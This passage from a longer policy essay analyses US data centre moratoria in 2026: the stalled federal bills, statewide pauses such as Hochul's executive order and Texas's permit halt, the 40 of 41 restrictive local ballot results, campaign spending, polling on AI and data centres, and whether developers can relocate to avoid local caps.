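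The moratorium's lead in co-sponsors seems to come mostly from its earlier start. It gained five in roughly its first ten weeks, and the superintelligence bill gained three in its first six, so both gained about one every two weeks. These numbers are too small to show which kind of limit House members prefer, and even 20 co-sponsors and a sponsor are less than 5% of the House.

Neither bill has left committee. Both Senate versions went to the Commerce Committee, so the same chair would decide whether to hold hearings on them. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

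The moratorium may have better prospects then, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that received the bill, said in June that Congress should enact a national moratorium (Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, and other current and incoming members called for one on 17 November (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026)). The Republican senator Josh Hawley had also urged his party to act in November. But President Trump wants more data centres, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

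Members of Congress are much more willing to make data centres pay for their electricity than to halt their construction. The House passed, by a large majority, a bill that would require state regulators to consider such charges, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Senators blocked a related bill by the Republican Jon Husted, which Trump said he would have signed. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), distinguished a coalition that wants accountability from one that is ready to halt construction nationally. Support for charging developers therefore does not imply support for a limit on compute.

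The industry argues against the moratorium by pointing to the losses it would impose on others. In March the Data Center Coalition said that a freeze would raise costs for families and small businesses, slow critical services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* reported the coalition's claim that data centres supported 4.7 million American jobs in 2023. That count is broad, and a freeze on new sites would leave most of those jobs in place. Trade groups also emphasised losses to others when they opposed SB 1047, speaking mainly for start-ups.

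### Pauses in the states

New York adopted the first statewide pause. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul suspended, for up to a year, new environmental permits for data centres that would use more than 50 megawatts. Hospitals, research centres and educational institutions are exempt (WXXI News, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). Officials can still decide applications they had already accepted as complete, and the pause ends once the state finishes its new environmental standards (WRFA, *Gov. Hochul Creates One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*, 2026).

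Companies and workers who expected to gain from construction objected to the pause. Tech:NYC, whose members include Meta and Google, warned that firms would invest elsewhere, and a plumbers' and pipefitters' union said the pause "kills good-paying union jobs" (WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026)). Tech:NYC also said it looked forward to working with the governor on the new rules. If an industry expects a pause to end within a year, it has more reason to try to influence the rules that follow than to fight the pause.

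| State | Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | One-year pause above 50 megawatts, by executive order | In force since July |
| New York | One-year pause from 20 megawatts, passed by the legislature | Awaiting the governor's decision by the end of the year |
| Texas | Halt to environmental permits and grid connections during a state audit | In force since August |
| Oregon | Pause on certain permits for new and expanded sites | Adopted |
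| Georgia | Temporary statewide pause | Promised by the incoming governor |
| Ohio | Conditional statewide moratorium | Promised by the incoming governor |
| Ohio | Ban on sites above 25 megawatts, by popular vote | Did not qualify for the 2026 ballot |
| Maine | Pause until November 2027 | Passed, then vetoed |

The Texas halt is the most surprising, because Greg Abbott, a Republican governor, imposed it in a state with about a quarter of the American data centre capacity due by 2030. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated him, campaigned for a full moratorium until the legislature passes protections. She takes office on 19 January.

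Governors in nine states have promised or imposed a pause. These states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41% of the national total, according to figures from the research firm Cleanview cited by Live Trading News. At one kilowatt per H100, that would be enough to power about ten times the world's chip stock at the end of 2025. Many proposed sites never get built, so the pauses affect much less real capacity. Goldman Sachs expects the halts to be short, and one of its strategists suggested that some companies might start building sooner to get ahead of new rules. Announcing a limit in advance could therefore speed up construction for a while.

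Most of these pauses depend on one official. Maine's legislature passed a pause, but the governor vetoed it. The next governor of New York or Texas could cancel an order as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's chip rule.

### Forty of 41 local measures

In April 2026, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a page on the election website Ballotpedia, listed only five local measures on data centres planned for the year. In June, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reported that early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 more measures and chose the more restrictive option in 40 of them (National Law Review, 2026).

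The most common type of measure, especially in the Midwest, limited a site's power demand, typically to 25 megawatts. Others imposed short pauses, some of 180 days, or required a public vote before a large project could proceed. At least six places chose to ban data centres outright. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, bans won 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on sites using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it.

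The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Its voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

Published totals range from about 40 to 45 measures. Free Press Journal cites a count of 41 by Ballotpedia and CNBC. Engadget used the tracker Data Centers on the Ballot, which listed 45: 33 restrictions passed, six likely to pass, five with no results yet, and Harwood. Rosebud Consulting later counted 44 approvals, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Adding Harwood brings that total to 45 as well.

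Some of the variation arises because some reporters wrote before every town had counted its votes. Differences in coverage may explain the rest. Ballotpedia normally follows local measures only in the 100 largest cities, state capitals, California and Virginia (Ballotpedia's *Local ballot measure elections in 2026*), and many of these votes took place in small towns. Compilers must also decide whether to count advisory votes and general rules on industrial projects. None of these choices changes the result much.

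The measures' 98% success rate is weaker evidence of national opinion than it seems, because the towns were not a random sample. Citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, according to Mother Jones, and people collect signatures where a project has already angered them. Even so, about 77% of the people who voted on these measures chose restriction, which suggests that opposition had spread far beyond the petitioners.

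### Money in the campaigns

Mother Jones reported a claim by Data Center Resistance, a group that campaigned for the restrictions, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to one. The claim isn't reliable without spending figures for individual measures. If it is even roughly right, the extra spending achieved very little.

Larger sums went to candidates. Mother Jones reported that Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI. He had many other reasons to support them, so this can't be counted as spending on data centres. In California, technology companies supplied at least 20% of all contributions to state legislative races. On the other side, the League of Conservation Voters spent $300,000 on online advertisements in Alabama that attacked Rhett Marques and blamed data centres for higher power bills.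 Marques lost to Shomari Figures, a sitting House member who co-sponsored the moratorium.

The local results fit the lobbying studies and Culpepper's account of prominent issues. A referendum also removes the stage at which lobbyists do best, because voters can only accept or reject the text, whereas a committee can change a definition or exempt a site at a company's request. The industry may do better later, when state officials decide how local rules apply to existing permits, or when judges hear challenges. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reported that business groups sued one city for putting a data centre referendum on its ballot, and that the judge let the vote go ahead but warned that its result might be invalid.

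### Why neighbours can win

People who live near a data centre live with problems such as noise, pollution and pressure on the water supply. They know one another, attend the same council meetings and can vote on the project. The people who would use its computing power are spread all over the world, and most will never know the project existed.

Suppose a data centre would cost each of a town's 10,000 residents $200 a year, or $2 million in total, and blocking it would cost AI users $20 million a year. Spread over a billion users, that loss is two cents each, too little to give any of them a reason to object. The residents will vote to block the project. Becker's argument that wasteful policies should lose doesn't hold here, because the users don't take part in the contest.

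In Wilson's terms, this is client politics as far as AI users are concerned. It becomes interest-group politics when the company behind the project and the construction unions fight back. But the company is usually an outsider with few local votes, and it may prefer building in another county to spending years on a dispute.

When a utility adds the cost of a data centre's power lines to all its customers' electricity bills, people who live 100 miles away pay too, so the issue spreads beyond the local area. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that concern about bills was equally strong in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming areas. Visible household bills turned voters against limits in the carbon pricing cases, but here they turn voters towards a limit because people attribute the increase to the data centres rather than to the restriction.

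The votes therefore can't show whether the public would accept higher costs for AI safety. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that power bills, noise and other local effects drove the backlash, not AI alone. A national limit on chip production would offer far less relief to any particular town, so its supporters could not expect the same petitioners to collect signatures for it.

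Developers can also try to buy off local opposition. On 5 November, two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity and infrastructure and to protect the local environment. This is the kind of compensation that Oye and Maxwell recommend, except that it goes to the neighbours instead of the regulated firm. The more opposition fades where developers pay, the more of it was about local costs rather than AI itself.

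### What existing sites may gain

New limits can help companies that have already built. Existing data centres face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents, and early market commentary suggests that sites with power and permits are becoming more valuable, according to National Law Review. State laws on vested rights often protect projects that already have approval, which works like grandfathering. The article is legal advice for developers and investors, who may welcome claims that their property has gained value, but its reasoning is sound. A 25-megawatt limit on new sites protects an existing 200-megawatt site next door from new rivals without restricting it.

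Investors did not expect the industry as a whole to gain. AI companies lost trillions of dollars in market value after the election, FOX 2 Detroit reported. These companies include chipmakers and developers that need more capacity, and investors were also reacting to a change of control in Congress.

Owners who earn higher rents under the local limits could come to defend them. They would have less reason to defend the federal bill, because it would also stop them from installing newer chips. They would still collect higher rents, but their sites would fall further behind each year.

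### What people tell pollsters

Opinion has moved quickly against data centres. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, 75% opposed data centre development in their communities, according to a Heatmap survey cited by The New Republic. The questions differ, and some people might neither welcome nor oppose a data centre, but 75% opposition leaves at most 25% in favour.

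Other polls found smaller majorities. Six in ten adults told the Pew Research Center that they would not be comfortable with a new data centre in their area, and 58% disliked politicians who supported building them nearby. In October, Ohio Northern University found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed construction in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and limits on power demand. These questions all concern sites near the respondent. Someone can oppose a data centre nearby but welcome one in another state, so the answers overstate support for a national freeze.

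Polls on AI itself find majorities for caution as well. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until scientists prove it safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once that proof exists, so fewer than 64% want a permanent ban. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults and estimated that 51% supported a pause on some AI research, while 25% opposed one.

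None of these questions includes a price. Banning a technology that doesn't exist yet seems free to the person answering, and the respondents who oppose a data centre nearby are thinking about harms they would avoid. Support for climate policy can fall sharply when people are asked to pay more for it. In a 2018 survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 57% of Americans said they would pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but only 23% would pay $40. In an experiment published in 2013, the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve randomly varied the terms of an imaginary climate agreement shown to people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Support fell sharply as the monthly cost to households rose.

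Researchers could test compute limits in the same way. They would describe the same limit to everybody, tell each randomly assigned group that it would add either nothing, $1 or $10 a month to the price of AI services, and compare support. The earlier estimate of $7.50 a year for an individual user is about 60 cents a month, less than the lowest price in the climate survey. An ordinary user might accept that, though more than 40% of Americans did not agree to pay even $1 a month for the climate. The experiment should also vary the promised benefit, since people may pay more to keep their water clean than to prevent a danger they have never seen.

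### How much the issue decided the election

An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Supporters of a moratorium have good reason to quote this figure, but it doesn't show whether those voters wanted more restriction or less. The question also combined data centres with all other AI issues, including jobs and safety. Voters could call several issues major, so the figure doesn't show how they ranked AI and data centres against other concerns.

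A Marquette University poll that did compare issues had a different result. Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked the subject below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal. The two findings are compatible, because a voter may care a good deal about data centres and still choose a candidate for other reasons. The ranking may also understate the issue a little, because someone angry about a power bill could well answer "cost of living".

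The results for candidates are just as hard to interpret. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race by about 50% to 45% after calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and opponents of data centres also won in Texas, Georgia and Michigan. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year. To separate the effect of the issue from the party's wider success, researchers would have to compare Democrats who campaigned on data centres with similar Democrats who did not. Durkin, whose polling found majorities against data centres, warned against concluding that the issue directly caused candidates' defeats.

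The local measures are better evidence of what voters want than the exit poll, because each was a vote on data centres alone. The exit poll is more useful for predicting what politicians will believe, and members of Congress who think colleagues lost seats over the issue may act on it whether or not they are right.

### Projects that can move

Almost all of these limits are less than a year old, and so far they may have cost AI users very little. If a town rejects a data centre and the company builds it 30 miles away, the town avoids the noise but the total supply of computing power stays the same. Developers can also split their work between distant sites. According to Live Trading News, Microsoft already links data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train a single model.

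Developers will find it harder to move as more places adopt limits. Epoch AI has calculated that developers could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 linked sites, according to the same column. Each site would need about 435 megawatts on average, more than 17 times the usual local cap. A developer would have to find 23 places without such a cap, or go abroad. The analyst Dan Ives expects that about 10% of planned American data centres "will not happen now", which would still leave most of the expansion in place.

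The political test of these limits will come when developers can no longer avoid them by relocating and the price of computing power rises. Businesses and AI users would then have a reason to oppose limits that now cost them nothing, and the Data Center Coalition could cite their higher computing costs. New York's pause will end too early to show whether this happens. By July 2027 the state must either let large projects apply again under its new standards or justify continuing the pause, and the companies waiting to apply will oppose an extension.
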